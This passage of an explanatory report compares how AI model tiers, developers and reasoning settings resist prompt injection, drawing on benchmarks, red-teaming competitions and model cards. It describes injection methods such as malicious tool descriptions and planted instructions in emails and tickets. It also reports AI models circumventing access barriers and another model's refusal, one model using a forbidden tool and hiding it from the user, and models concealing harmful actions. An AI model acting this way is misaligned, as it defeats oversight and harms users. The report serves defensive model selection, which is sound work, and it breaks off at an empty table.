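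More capable models are also better at following many rules at once, which matters because a builder's instructions to a planning step can run to pages. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on drafting documents from an outline in which each section had its own requirements, such as a language, a word to repeat or a point to cover. On short documents with few requirements, GPT-5.5 scored 0.97 and the small GPT-5 nano scored 0.71. With the most requirements, GPT-5.5 still scored 0.93, but GPT-5 nano fell to 0.47.

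The researchers then kept the number of requirements in one section constant and added more elsewhere in the document. With each increase, GPT-5 nano's score on the unchanged section fell by 5.5% on average, compared with 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So the small model became worse at following a rule because it had unrelated rules to follow elsewhere. The mail assistant, for example, could fail to apply a payment limit after somebody adds ten lines about tone and signatures.

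The comparison doesn't separate tier from generation, because GPT-5 nano is older than the other two models. The advantage also disappeared when there was no outline and every requirement applied to the whole document. In that format, GPT-5 nano averaged 0.71, the same as GPT-5.5 and slightly more than Sol's 0.66. The test also included no attacks, so it measures how well models follow legitimate instructions, not how well they reject illegitimate ones.

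OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra compare three tiers of the same generation on behaviour closer to an agent's work. In the overwriting test, someone else's changes appear in the files while the agent is working, and the agent has to finish without destroying them. The confirmation test checks whether the agent asks the user before a risky action. The workplace test uses simulated email, sales and project software, where ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources make mistakes easy.

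| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids overwriting data (higher is better) | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Avoids overwriting and completes the task correctly | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Confirms financial transactions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Confirms high-stakes communication | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Confirms other actions | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Harmful outcomes at work, no confirmation policy (lower is better) | 18.8% | 13.5% | 19.7% |
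| Harmful outcomes at work, with confirmation policy | 8.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |

The tiers differ in the expected order on overwriting. Luna destroys data in 27% of runs and Sol in 17%, and Luna completes fewer tasks in the runs where it does no damage. The older GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 on avoidance, better than any of these tiers. OpenAI used extra cautionary prompts for earlier models and trained GPT-5.6 to work without them, so a newer model can lose a little caution when its developer tries to make it more independent.

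The three tiers are practically equal on confirmations, probably because asking before a payment is a simple rule that OpenAI trains into the models and also states in the system message. Noticing that a file has changed unexpectedly takes more attention, and no rule can list every case in advance.

In the workplace test, Terra did better than Sol, and Luna did about as well as Sol. Giving Luna the written confirmation policy cut its rate of harmful outcomes by nearly two thirds, to well below Sol's rate without the policy. For this kind of mistake, adding the policy helped more than moving up two tiers within GPT-5.6, from Luna to Sol. Moving to GPT-6 Astra helped more than either, with harmful outcomes in 3.4% of cases without the policy and 3.0% with it.

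### When following instructions well helps the attacker

The evidence for the opposite view comes mostly from older or smaller models. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The model reads a description of each tool before it starts work. In each of the study's 1,348 cases, built around 45 real tool servers, a malicious tool's description contained instructions to misuse a different, legitimate tool. Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases.

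Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more susceptible because the attack exploits their better ability to follow instructions. Their clearest evidence comes from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which can run with or without reasoning before they act. The models come in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. The largest Qwen3 model uses only some of its parameters for each token.

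| Qwen3 model | Parameters used per token | Attack success without reasoning | Attack success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 235 billion | 22 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |
| 32 billion | 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |

Reasoning made the attack much more successful at every model size. The effect of size is less clear, and four models from one family are too few to establish it. The attack's success doesn't rise or fall steadily with total parameters. It rises with parameters used per token from the 14-billion model upwards, but the smallest model doesn't follow this pattern.

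Part of the effect may also be that a small model can look safe because it is unable to carry out the attack. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called the right legitimate tool to do the damage. In 18.9% of the failed attacks, the description misled the agent, but the agent called the malicious tool instead.

Tool descriptions also differ from emails because a model has good reason to follow them. They explain how the tools work, and the builder has normally approved them. In *Same Payload, Different Channel*, Syed and Yasaei (2026) placed identical malicious text in different parts of the input. Against models trained specifically for agent work, the text succeeded 53.3% of the time in a tool's description and 6.7% of the time in a tool's output. The MCPTox results therefore show the risk of installing tools from unknown sources, but they are a poor guide to what happens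 when the mail assistant reads a hostile message.

A smaller study, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Small Language Models*, claims that better instruction following increases susceptibility to injection. It tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters against three kinds of attack hidden in web content. The 0.5-billion and 3-billion models failed all three, and the 1.5-billion model resisted one. But each model faced each kind of attack only once, so the difference between the two larger models rests on a single run. In that run, the 3-billion model described the hidden text without obeying it, and the study counted the description as a leak. The models also had no tools. The results are a reason not to let very small models read untrusted text unprotected, but they can't show whether susceptibility rises with model size.

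Persistence is a more worrying side of capability in the large models of 2026. OpenAI tested how its models react to barriers such as an access-denied error. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, although it should have stopped. In another test, a browsing agent came across a simulated message board with instructions to, for example, disclose private information. Sol followed them in 52% of runs. An agent that tries anything to finish its task is also more likely to follow a stranger's instructions. GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Sol, yet it circumvented barriers in only 19% of runs and never followed the message board's instructions, so OpenAI reduced this behaviour without making the model weaker.

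### Requests that fit the user's task

How much an attacker asks for may matter more than how capable the model is. A preliminary experiment gave sixteen large open-weight models a question about the weather and a tool result containing a forecast and a planted request. The models complied in 85 of 96 trials (88.5%) when the request was to include a code word somewhere in the answer, but in only 33 of 96 (34.4%) when it was to ignore the question and reply with just the code word. They obeyed more often when they could fit the request in alongside the user's task.

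The exact figures deserve caution. Each model had only six trials per version, and six runs of one model provide less information than one run each of six models. A trial counted as a success for the attacker whenever the code word appeared without a warning to the user, which is almost exactly the instruction in the first version. A harmless code word is also an obvious sign of a test, and the written reasoning of one model, Qwen3.5, shows it guessing what the examiner wanted.

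A harder version of the test gave the models a refund tool and planted the request in a customer's support ticket. Twelve of the sixteen models issued a fraudulent refund at least once, and it happened in 34 of 144 trials overall. That rate, 24%, is much lower than 88.5%, but it measures real actions.

McCauley and colleagues found a compatible pattern in a far larger test of 2,688 scenarios and 32 model configurations. Several models resisted unauthorised tool actions more reliably than they resisted planted instructions to change the language or facts of their answers. In the mail assistant, an altered answer is enough to do harm because later steps rely on the reading step's notes.

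### What depends on training

Following instructions is a different skill from choosing between conflicting ones. In McCauley and colleagues' test, models followed the system's rules over a user's conflicting wishes 84.6% of the time on average, but followed the user's task over a conflicting tool result only 69.6% of the time. A good score on one didn't guarantee a good score on the other, so a builder who has seen a model obey a long system prompt still doesn't know how it will respond to malicious instructions in an email.

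Small models can learn to choose better between conflicting instructions. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, noticed that existing training sets contained conflicts over how to do a task but none between two complete tasks. They generated 9,544 artificial examples in which the system message and the user's message each tell the model to process the other as text. The correct response follows the system message and treats the user's message only as text to process. They measured conflict resistance as performance with a conflict divided by performance without one. After training, it rose by 34.3 percentage points for a model with 9 billion parameters and by 19.4 points for one with 12 billion, with little change in ordinary performance. The models also became better at resisting instructions planted in tool results,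 which the training had not included. The researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the trained models, so the improvement may be smaller against them.

Syed and Yasaei's comparison of ten open-weight models also suggests that training matters more than size. They measured how much less often a model follows a malicious instruction when it comes through a tool than when it comes from the user. The difference was 35.8 percentage points for general-purpose models and 11.6 for models trained for agent work, while size had almost no effect. Attacks through tools succeeded at nearly the same rate against both groups, about 41% for the agent models and 42% for the general-purpose models. The general-purpose models had a larger difference because they followed the same instructions from the user much more often.

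Recognising an attack isn't enough to stop it either. In 62 of 86 trials of the code-word experiment, Qwen3.5's reasoning identified the planted text as a prompt injection. It never told the user, and it complied 39 times. A more intelligent model might have recognised the other 24, but that wouldn't have helped unless it had also been trained to act on what it recognised.

Capability is likely to matter when a workflow step requires the model to follow many rules at once, notice that an action would destroy somebody's work, or recognize a plausible lie. The developer's training mainly determines whether the model obeys instructions in an email, stops at a barrier, or asks before paying. Developers can give this training to cheap and expensive models alike, so a builder has to check each tier's test results.

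## Tiers and reasoning settings within one developer's range

The newest flagships perform best in the latest results. In Gray Swan's September test, attackers succeeded against GPT-6 Astra within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases. OpenAI reported a rate of 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, in the same test. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled, so some of the improvement may come from those safeguards rather than the model itself. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5.1 as its most robust model so far on this benchmark, which puts it ahead of Opus 5, one tier down.

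Customers who pay for the top-tier model, Fable 5.1, have some of their requests answered by Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic had already found in July that Opus 5 with a fallback to Opus 4.8 behaved slightly worse on some measures than Opus 5 alone, because Opus 4.8 was less well behaved. Anthropic still considers the combination safer because Opus 4.8 is also less capable.

Most of these comparisons are between one release and the next. OpenAI likewise says that its cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which it added on 22 September, resist injection substantially better than their predecessors. A builder deciding which model should read the company's mail needs to know how several tiers from about the same time respond to the same attacks. The most useful figures for this decision are from July and August 2026 and cover the previous generation of both ranges.

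### The same attacks on three tiers

The July version of Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark used attacks from a public competition like the one Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Every model in the comparison reasoned before acting. The table lists each developer's models from highest to lowest tier. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, with looser safeguards.

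| Developer | Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

The OpenAI rows are the better evidence about tiers because OpenAI released all three models together. Attacks succeeded more often at each lower tier, and more than twice as often against Luna as against Sol. The score is an average over 28 scenarios, so one scenario can change it by at most 3.6 percentage points. The 23.9-point gap between Luna and Sol must therefore come from at least seven scenarios.

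The evidence from Anthropic's models is weaker. Sonnet 5 trails Opus 5 by 3.9 points, a gap that two scenarios could account for, and the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is even smaller. The three models also came out at different times, and Opus 5 may have done slightly better than Mythos 5, despite its lower tier, because it is newer. Opus 4.8, an earlier model from the same tier as Opus 5, scored 5.5%, about the same as Sonnet 5.

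OpenAI's flagship barely improved between GPT-5.5, which scored 20.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same test, a builder who upgraded to the newer release but switched from the flagship to Luna would have ended up with a much less resistant agent.

Gray Swan kept only attacks that worked on several models, which may exaggerate the gap between tiers. Such attacks probably exploit common weaknesses, and smaller models may have more of them. The flagship's advantage could be smaller than the table shows when an attacker tailors a message to one model. But the selection is realistic for criminals who send the same email to many companies, because they also want attacks that work on several models.

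### OpenAI's attacker reverses the order

On 3 August, OpenAI added results from its own attacker, GPT-Red, to the GPT-5.6 card. TechRepublic reports average success rates for indirect attacks of 3.77% against Sol (the flagship), 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna (the cheapest model).

OpenAI had also published scores from two tests with known attacks in July. One test planted instructions in the output of connectors, which link a model to outside services, and the other used stronger attacks on search and function-calling. The table converts those scores into failure rates, assuming each score is the share of attacks the model resisted.

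| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-Red, indirect attacks, per attempt | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Known attacks, search and function-calling | 9.0% | 5.4% | 10.3% |
| Known attacks, connectors | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The connector test was too easy to rank the models, and OpenAI dropped both tests of known attacks in September because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. The other three tests each ranked the models differently.

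Much of the difference in size between Gray Swan's figures and GPT-Red's comes from the number of attempts. OpenAI divides successful attacks by all queries to the defending model, which gives a single-attempt rate. That rate was 3.77% for Sol, close to Gray Swan's single-attempt rate of 3.1%. But the number of attempts doesn't explain why the order of the models changed. In Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on Luna succeeded within 15 attempts in 43.9% of cases. If attempts at a scenario are independent, at least 3.8% of single attempts on Luna must succeed, so it would do worse than Sol even if the attacker had only one try.

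The scenarios probably aren't the main reason either, because OpenAI says its indirect test uses scenarios similar to those of the "indirect prompt injection challenge". That challenge appears to be the public competition or an earlier round of it. In OpenAI's version, the attacker controls a single message, and an attack succeeds if it makes the model perform a task the user didn't request.

The source of the attacks is a more likely explanation. People wrote Gray Swan's attacks, whereas OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 with the same attacker it had used in training. If all three tiers had this training, that could explain why their scores on OpenAI's test are within one percentage point of each other. The larger models may be better at applying what they learned to attacks from other sources, which would explain why the tiers are so far apart on Gray Swan's test.

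This explanation fits the figures, but two tests can't establish it. They also differ in how success was judged and in whether the attacks reached the model through OpenAI's public service. A better-controlled test would run both sets of attacks on all three models with the same judge and settings.

OpenAI's result isn't a good reason to prefer Luna. With rates this low, a gap of 0.83 points would be clearly larger than chance only after roughly 3,600 independent attempts on each model, and repeated attempts at the same scenario aren't independent. The result does show that a small model can match a large one against attacks that its developer has trained it to resist. For the mail assistant, Gray Swan's ranking deserves more weight because strangers don't have GPT-Red, though an attacker who builds a similar tool could still produce attacks closer to those in OpenAI's test.

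The two kinds of test also show different amounts of improvement in newer models. On the known attacks against search and function-calling, OpenAI's scores rose from 0.423 for GPT-5.1 to 0.568 for GPT-5.2, 0.697 for GPT-5.4 and 0.910 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Each increase is larger than any gap between the GPT-5.6 tiers. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the gaps between tiers were large, but the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol was negligible.

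From Sol to Astra, the failure rate fell by a factor of 18 in OpenAI's indirect prompt injection test but only by a factor of about three in Gray Swan's. Builders who rely on results from the developer's own attacker are therefore likely to overestimate the benefit of upgrading.

### The order changes with the surface

Anthropic's models rank differently in its adaptive tests depending on whether the agent writes code, operates a computer through its screen or browses the web. The table gives the July results with thinking enabled and without added safeguards. The attacker had 200 attempts at each coding and computer-use scenario, and 10 at each browser scenario.

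| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40 scenarios) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |

Sonnet 5, the cheapest of these models, had the lowest rates in coding and in the browser but was the weakest of the four on Gray Swan's benchmark. It also did worse than Opus 5 and Mythos 5 in computer use.

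Some of these differences mean little. In coding, Anthropic describes the three newer models as falling within a narrow band of low rates. In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successful attacks on Opus 5 came from one scenario, while those on Sonnet 5 came from four. With only 14 scenarios, that difference could easily be chance.

In the browser tests, attackers broke Sonnet 5 in nine scenarios and Opus 5 in eleven, which is practically a tie. But the success rate per attempt was four times as high against Opus 5, because the attacks that worked on it tended to work repeatedly. About 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, on average more than four in each scenario where it failed. About 12 succeeded against Sonnet 5, little more than one per failed scenario. An attacker who can send only one message would have a better chance against Opus 5, but one who can keep trying would find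 almost as many vulnerable scenarios with Sonnet 5.

Mythos 5, the most expensive model in the comparison, was compromised in more than half of the browser scenarios, almost as often as Opus 4.8, and this result is not due to chance. When Anthropic introduced Mythos 5 in June, it reported that the model had achieved the best result yet on the Gray Swan benchmark then in use, but that result was a poor guide to the model's resistance in the browser.

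In the browser test, a model's release date predicts its result better than its tier does. The two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, have attack success rates around 30%, while the newer Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 have rates below 4%. Anthropic may have changed its training between releases, and it reported that Sonnet 5 was safer as an agent than Sonnet 4.6, especially in resisting injection. The choice of attacks may also have contributed. If testers developed July's attacks on Opus 4.7, as they did September's, the attacks would probably work best on models trained similarly to Opus 4.7.

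Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 reduced the attack success rate by a factor of about 13 in both coding and computer use, and by a factor of more than eight in the browser. Among the three newer models, the highest and lowest rates differed by less than a factor of two in coding and by a factor of about four in computer use. The gap between tiers was larger than the gap between the two Opus releases only in the browser, where the higher tier was less resistant. For a builder using Opus 4.8, these results favour moving to Opus 5 over moving up to Mythos 5. The browser figures are for the models without safeguards. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no browser attack succeeded against any of the three newer models.

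Claude Opus 4.6, an older flagship, also resisted attacks unevenly. Attacks often succeeded when it operated a computer through its screen, but VentureBeat reported that none succeeded in a coding environment. The programmer Simon Willison described a challenge in which people emailed an assistant running Opus 4.6 and tried to make it leak a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded.

The challenge is encouraging for anyone building a mail assistant, but it tested a flagship model whose instructions explicitly forbade revealing secrets or running commands in response to an email. It doesn't show how well a small model would do, or whether the same rules would stop a model from acting on a false notice that a supplier has changed its bank account. Willison thinks the developers' training is making injection much harder, but still advises against production systems in which an attack could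 do irreversible damage.

None of Anthropic's three adaptive tests in July included a Haiku model, though Haiku is the tier most likely to be used for reading mail. Sonnet 5's good results can't be assumed to hold for Haiku, because the ranking of even neighbouring tiers changed from one surface to the next.

### Following legitimate rules

A tier that resists prompt injection well may still follow its developer's rules less reliably. Anthropic places Sonnet 5 below its Opus and Mythos models in capability, and found that it also did worse than them on most measures of alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developer intends. Yet Sonnet 5 was the most resistant of these models to injections in the browser. Alignment and injection resistance are separate properties, and a single safety score for each tier would hide the difference.

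Opus 5's results in Anthropic's automated audit of behaviour were also uneven. Its overall alignment score was better than that of Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, and it behaved recklessly much less often. But it ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5 and about as often as Opus 4.8. If the mail assistant's instructions include a payment limit, how often a model ignores constraints is more relevant than its overall score.

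Mythos 5.1, the September model, is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints. However, Anthropic found that it accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. For example, an employee or a supplier might tell the mail assistant by email that a manager has approved an unusually large invoice. Moving the planning step up from Opus 5 might therefore make the assistant more likely to follow the written limit, but also more likely to believe a false report that someone has waived it. Anthropic gives these as general tendencies, so a builder would have to test how strong they are in a particular workflow. It would be safer for the harness to check the company's own records for the approval than for any model to judge whether the claim is true.

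### Reasoning effort as a second setting

Builders can also change how much a model reasons before it acts. Anthropic lets them switch extended thinking on or off for some models, and OpenAI offers several levels of reasoning effort. Reasoning adds tokens, which developers charge for as output.

Reasoning tokens add little to the bill on a cheap model. If Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 500 tokens of reasoning about each of the company's 10,000 daily messages, the reading step would cost $3.75 a day instead of $1.25. Using Fable 5.2 for the same step would cost about $100 a day, even without additional reasoning. More reasoning on a small model would therefore be much cheaper than a higher tier, if it gave as much protection.

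Early research suggested that more reasoning might make models more resistant to attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini use more computation for reasoning. Many attacks, including instructions planted in web pages, then succeeded less often, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The researchers hadn't trained the models against these attacks. They also found exceptions, as well as attacks that targeted the reasoning itself by making a model think too little or waste its effort.

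Results for the 2026 Claude models are mixed. The table gives success rates per attempt without added safeguards, from Anthropic's July tests except where marked.

| Model and test | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, coding | 17.44% (38 of 40 scenarios) | 7.03% (23 of 40) |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 6.21% (9 of 14) | 7.14% (7 of 14) |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 17.8% (60 of 129) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
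| Opus 5, computer use, September | 3.57% | 0.18% |
| Opus 5, browser | 4.30% (15 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Sonnet 5, browser | 1.01% (7 of 129) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |

For Opus 4.8, thinking cut the attack success rate by more than half in coding but nearly doubled it in the browser. Both effects also appear in the number of scenarios broken, and both are too large to dismiss as chance. Thinking had no clear effect in computer use, where the success rate per attempt rose slightly but the number of broken scenarios fell.

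Thinking made Opus 5 much more resistant in computer use, but in the browser it made almost no difference to either Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. It reduced resistance only for the older Opus 4.8, in the browser.

The table leaves out July's coding and computer-use comparisons for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 because Gray Swan mislabelled some runs as "without thinking". If both of Opus 5's coding runs used thinking, they show how much results vary under the same setting. Attackers succeeded in 0.41% of attempts and eight scenarios in one run, and in 0.56% of attempts and 13 scenarios in the other. Sonnet 5's two computer-use rates were further apart, at 6.04% and 2.25%. Either one of those runs was correctly labelled "without thinking", or results from 14 scenarios can vary a great deal.

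Anthropic doesn't explain why thinking had opposite effects on Opus 4.8 in the coding and browser tests. Reasoning may help the model notice an instruction that is clearly out of place, such as a line in a code file that has nothing to do with the user's request. But a web page can supply a believable reason for an unusual step, and a model that reasons about the page may be persuaded by it. The difference could also come from the style of attack rather than the browser itself, because Gray Swan's automated tool attacked the coding agents, while professional testers wrote the browser attacks.

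An incident from Anthropic's internal monitoring shows how reasoning can lead a model away from a rule. A near-final version of Opus 5 had clear instructions not to use command-line tools to fetch web pages. When its permitted tool couldn't open a page, the model noted the rule in its reasoning, called it absurd and eventually settled on a reading under which it didn't apply. It then fetched the page with the forbidden tool and didn't tell the user. No attacker was involved, but a planted message could exploit the same tendency by giving the model an excuse.

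In Wang and colleagues' study of malicious tool descriptions, the Qwen3 models also became much more vulnerable with reasoning on, at all four sizes. Although those models are older and the attack is different, this result and Opus 4.8's browser results are evidence against treating reasoning as a general defence. But reasoning made Opus 4.8 much less vulnerable in coding and Opus 5 much less vulnerable in computer use, which is equally strong evidence against switching it off for safety. A builder therefore has to test both settings on the surface where the agent will work.

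Higher effort can also make ordinary work less reliable. Some outside users who tried Opus 5 before its release told Anthropic that it overthought and performed worse at higher effort levels. Anthropic staff saw it repeatedly reconsider its answers and repeat checks it had already done. In a reading step that handles thousands of messages, this repetition would make the work slower and more expensive, even if it did no other harm.

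OpenAI uses different effort levels for different tests. Its September tests of whether models respect restrictions give results at maximum effort. In one of them, after a second model refused to approve an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying similar commands. GPT-6 Astra never did. Both models ran at the same setting, so the results can't show whether Sol would respect restrictions more often at lower effort.

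By contrast, OpenAI measured the safety of a new August version of Sol at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people would use it that way. OpenAI's updated *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports a perfect score for Sol on the connector test. July's version had also scored 1.000, so the test was too easy to show any effect of reasoning effort. ChatGPT switched to the August version, while ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, kept the July one. A builder using a published score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" therefore has to check which version OpenAI tested and at what reasoning setting.

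## Capability and resistance across developers

The choice of developer can matter more than the choice of tier. In Gray Swan's July test, the mid-priced Claude Sonnet 5 was far more resistant to prompt injection than OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. The best model from any developer other than Anthropic was Muse Spark, and attackers succeeded against it within 15 attempts in 16.5% of cases, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). It would help builders choosing between vendors to know whether general capability scores predict resistance, because nearly every new model has such scores and many have no injection results.

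### A competition with 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine developers. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents with tools such as email or shopping accounts, 15 involved coding agents and 8 involved agents that operate a computer through its screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

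In most scenarios, an attempt counted as successful only if the agent performed the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the reply. This criterion covers the case that worries builders most, in which nobody notices the attack. But an agent that paid a criminal and then told the user counted as having resisted. If the mail assistant works overnight, the user reads that report in the morning, after the money is gone.

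Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. An attack counted as successful only if the model both performed the harmful action and concealed it, so harmful actions were more common than these rates suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those cases. Opus 4.5 concealed it in only 23.7% of such cases, so it must have performed the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

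The attackers were unusually well informed. They saw the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. The organisers also asked developers to switch off their filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. However, successes against each model kept growing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, points out that there was no sign of a plateau, so a low rate per attempt offers limited protection against someone who keeps trying.

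The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results depend heavily on what a few skilled people chose to try. This probably didn't distort the ranking much, because participants saw the models under random names, most models were attacked by 130 to 160 different people, and models with more attackers didn't have clearly higher rates.

### What a correlation from 13 models can show

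Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Models with higher scores tended to have lower attack success rates (r = −0.31, p = 0.3), but a linear fit would account for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success. If there were no relationship, a sample of 13 models would still show a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time.

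This is only weak evidence that capability has an effect, but it doesn't show that the effect is absent. With 13 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.55 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. The standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, which covers a strong protective effect, no effect and a modest harmful one. Even that interval is too narrow, because it assumes the 13 models are independent. Three came from Anthropic and two each from OpenAI and Amazon, and models from one developer share much of their training. A science exam is also an odd way to measure the relevant capability, which is judging whose instructions to follow.

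The researchers consider developer and training more important than capability because models with similar science scores had very different attack rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks succeeded against them in 8.5% and 4.8% of attempts, respectively. Part of this gap arises because Kimi K2 can't process images, so it wasn't tested on the computer-use scenarios, where attacks on Gemini succeeded most often, at 16.2%. Without those scenarios, Gemini would still rank last, but by a smaller margin.

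Other large comparisons had similar results. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped to analyse the competition, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that models differed sharply in resistance, and that these differences didn't correlate uniformly with capability. Analysts of an earlier competition, in which Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, reached a similar conclusion. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), a benchmark of 34 models, found no correlation between a model's size and its security.

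Within Anthropic's range, resistance followed the tiers. Attacks succeeded in 1.3% of attempts against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. However, the models weren't tested under the same conditions, because Haiku reasoned before acting and the other two didn't. Concealment also accounts for some of the difference, since an attack counted as successful only if the model both performed the harmful action and met the concealment condition. Haiku met that condition in 41.9% of the cases where it performed the harmful action, compared with 23.7% for Opus. These shares imply that Haiku performed the harmful action in about 3.1% of attempts and Opus in about 2.1%. Haiku's rate of harmful action was therefore about one and a half times Opus's, a smaller gap than in attack success, where Haiku's rate was more than two and a half times Opus's.

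A newer release can matter more for resistance than a higher tier. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, a cheaper model from the newer generation, resisted attacks better than Nova 1 Premier, the top model of the older generation.

### Attacks transfer downwards

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The table shows how well attacks that had succeeded against one model worked on the rest.

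| Attacks that had beaten | Success against other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% against Opus 4.5, over 10% against every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% against Opus 4.5, 1% against Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% against more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat the most robust model usually had a good chance against any of the others, but attacks that beat the weakest models almost never worked on the strongest. The researchers suggest that attacks can get past strong training only by exploiting basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, and that many models share such weaknesses. With small changes, one family of attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

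The way people compete may also have contributed. A participant who had an attack that worked on several models would naturally try it on Opus 4.5, so the attacks that beat Opus may include many that were already known to work widely. The sample is also small, at 44 attacks. Even so, the pattern holds across most of the results table, not just for Opus.

An attack developed against a flagship model will therefore often work against cheaper, weaker models too. This makes a weaker model a poor second check on a stronger one.

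The result also means that, in any ranking based on a shared set of attacks, the gaps between models depend on the mix of attacks. Only 1.6% of the 2,679 attacks had originally beaten Opus 4.5, while 35% came from three of the most vulnerable models. Across the whole set, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time against Qwen3 VL.

The mix of attacks in a test can greatly change the measured gap between two models, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose attacks that beat weak models succeed 1% of the time against a strong model and 30% against a middling one, while attacks that beat strong models succeed 50% and 60% of the time. If 2% of the attacks in the test are of the harder kind, the overall attack success rate is 2.0% for the strong model and 30.6% for the middling one. If half are, the rates are 25.5% and 45%. The strong model does better in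 both tests, but the middling model looks 15 times as vulnerable in the first and less than twice as vulnerable in the second.

A shared attack set can be fair, in the sense that every model faces the same messages, and still be a poor measure of the size of the gap between two tiers. For example, the gap between GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol on Gray Swan's July benchmark would probably shrink if the set contained only attacks that had already succeeded against Sol.

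### GPT-5 does the attacker's work as well

Expensive models fare less well on INFUSE, the command-line benchmark by Nguyen and colleagues. The researchers ran 19 models in the same simple harness on 40 long tasks, such as fixing bugs or deploying software. The table shows some of the results without added defences.

| Model | Attack success, language-model judge | Attack success, programs | User's task completed under attack |
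|---|---|---|---|
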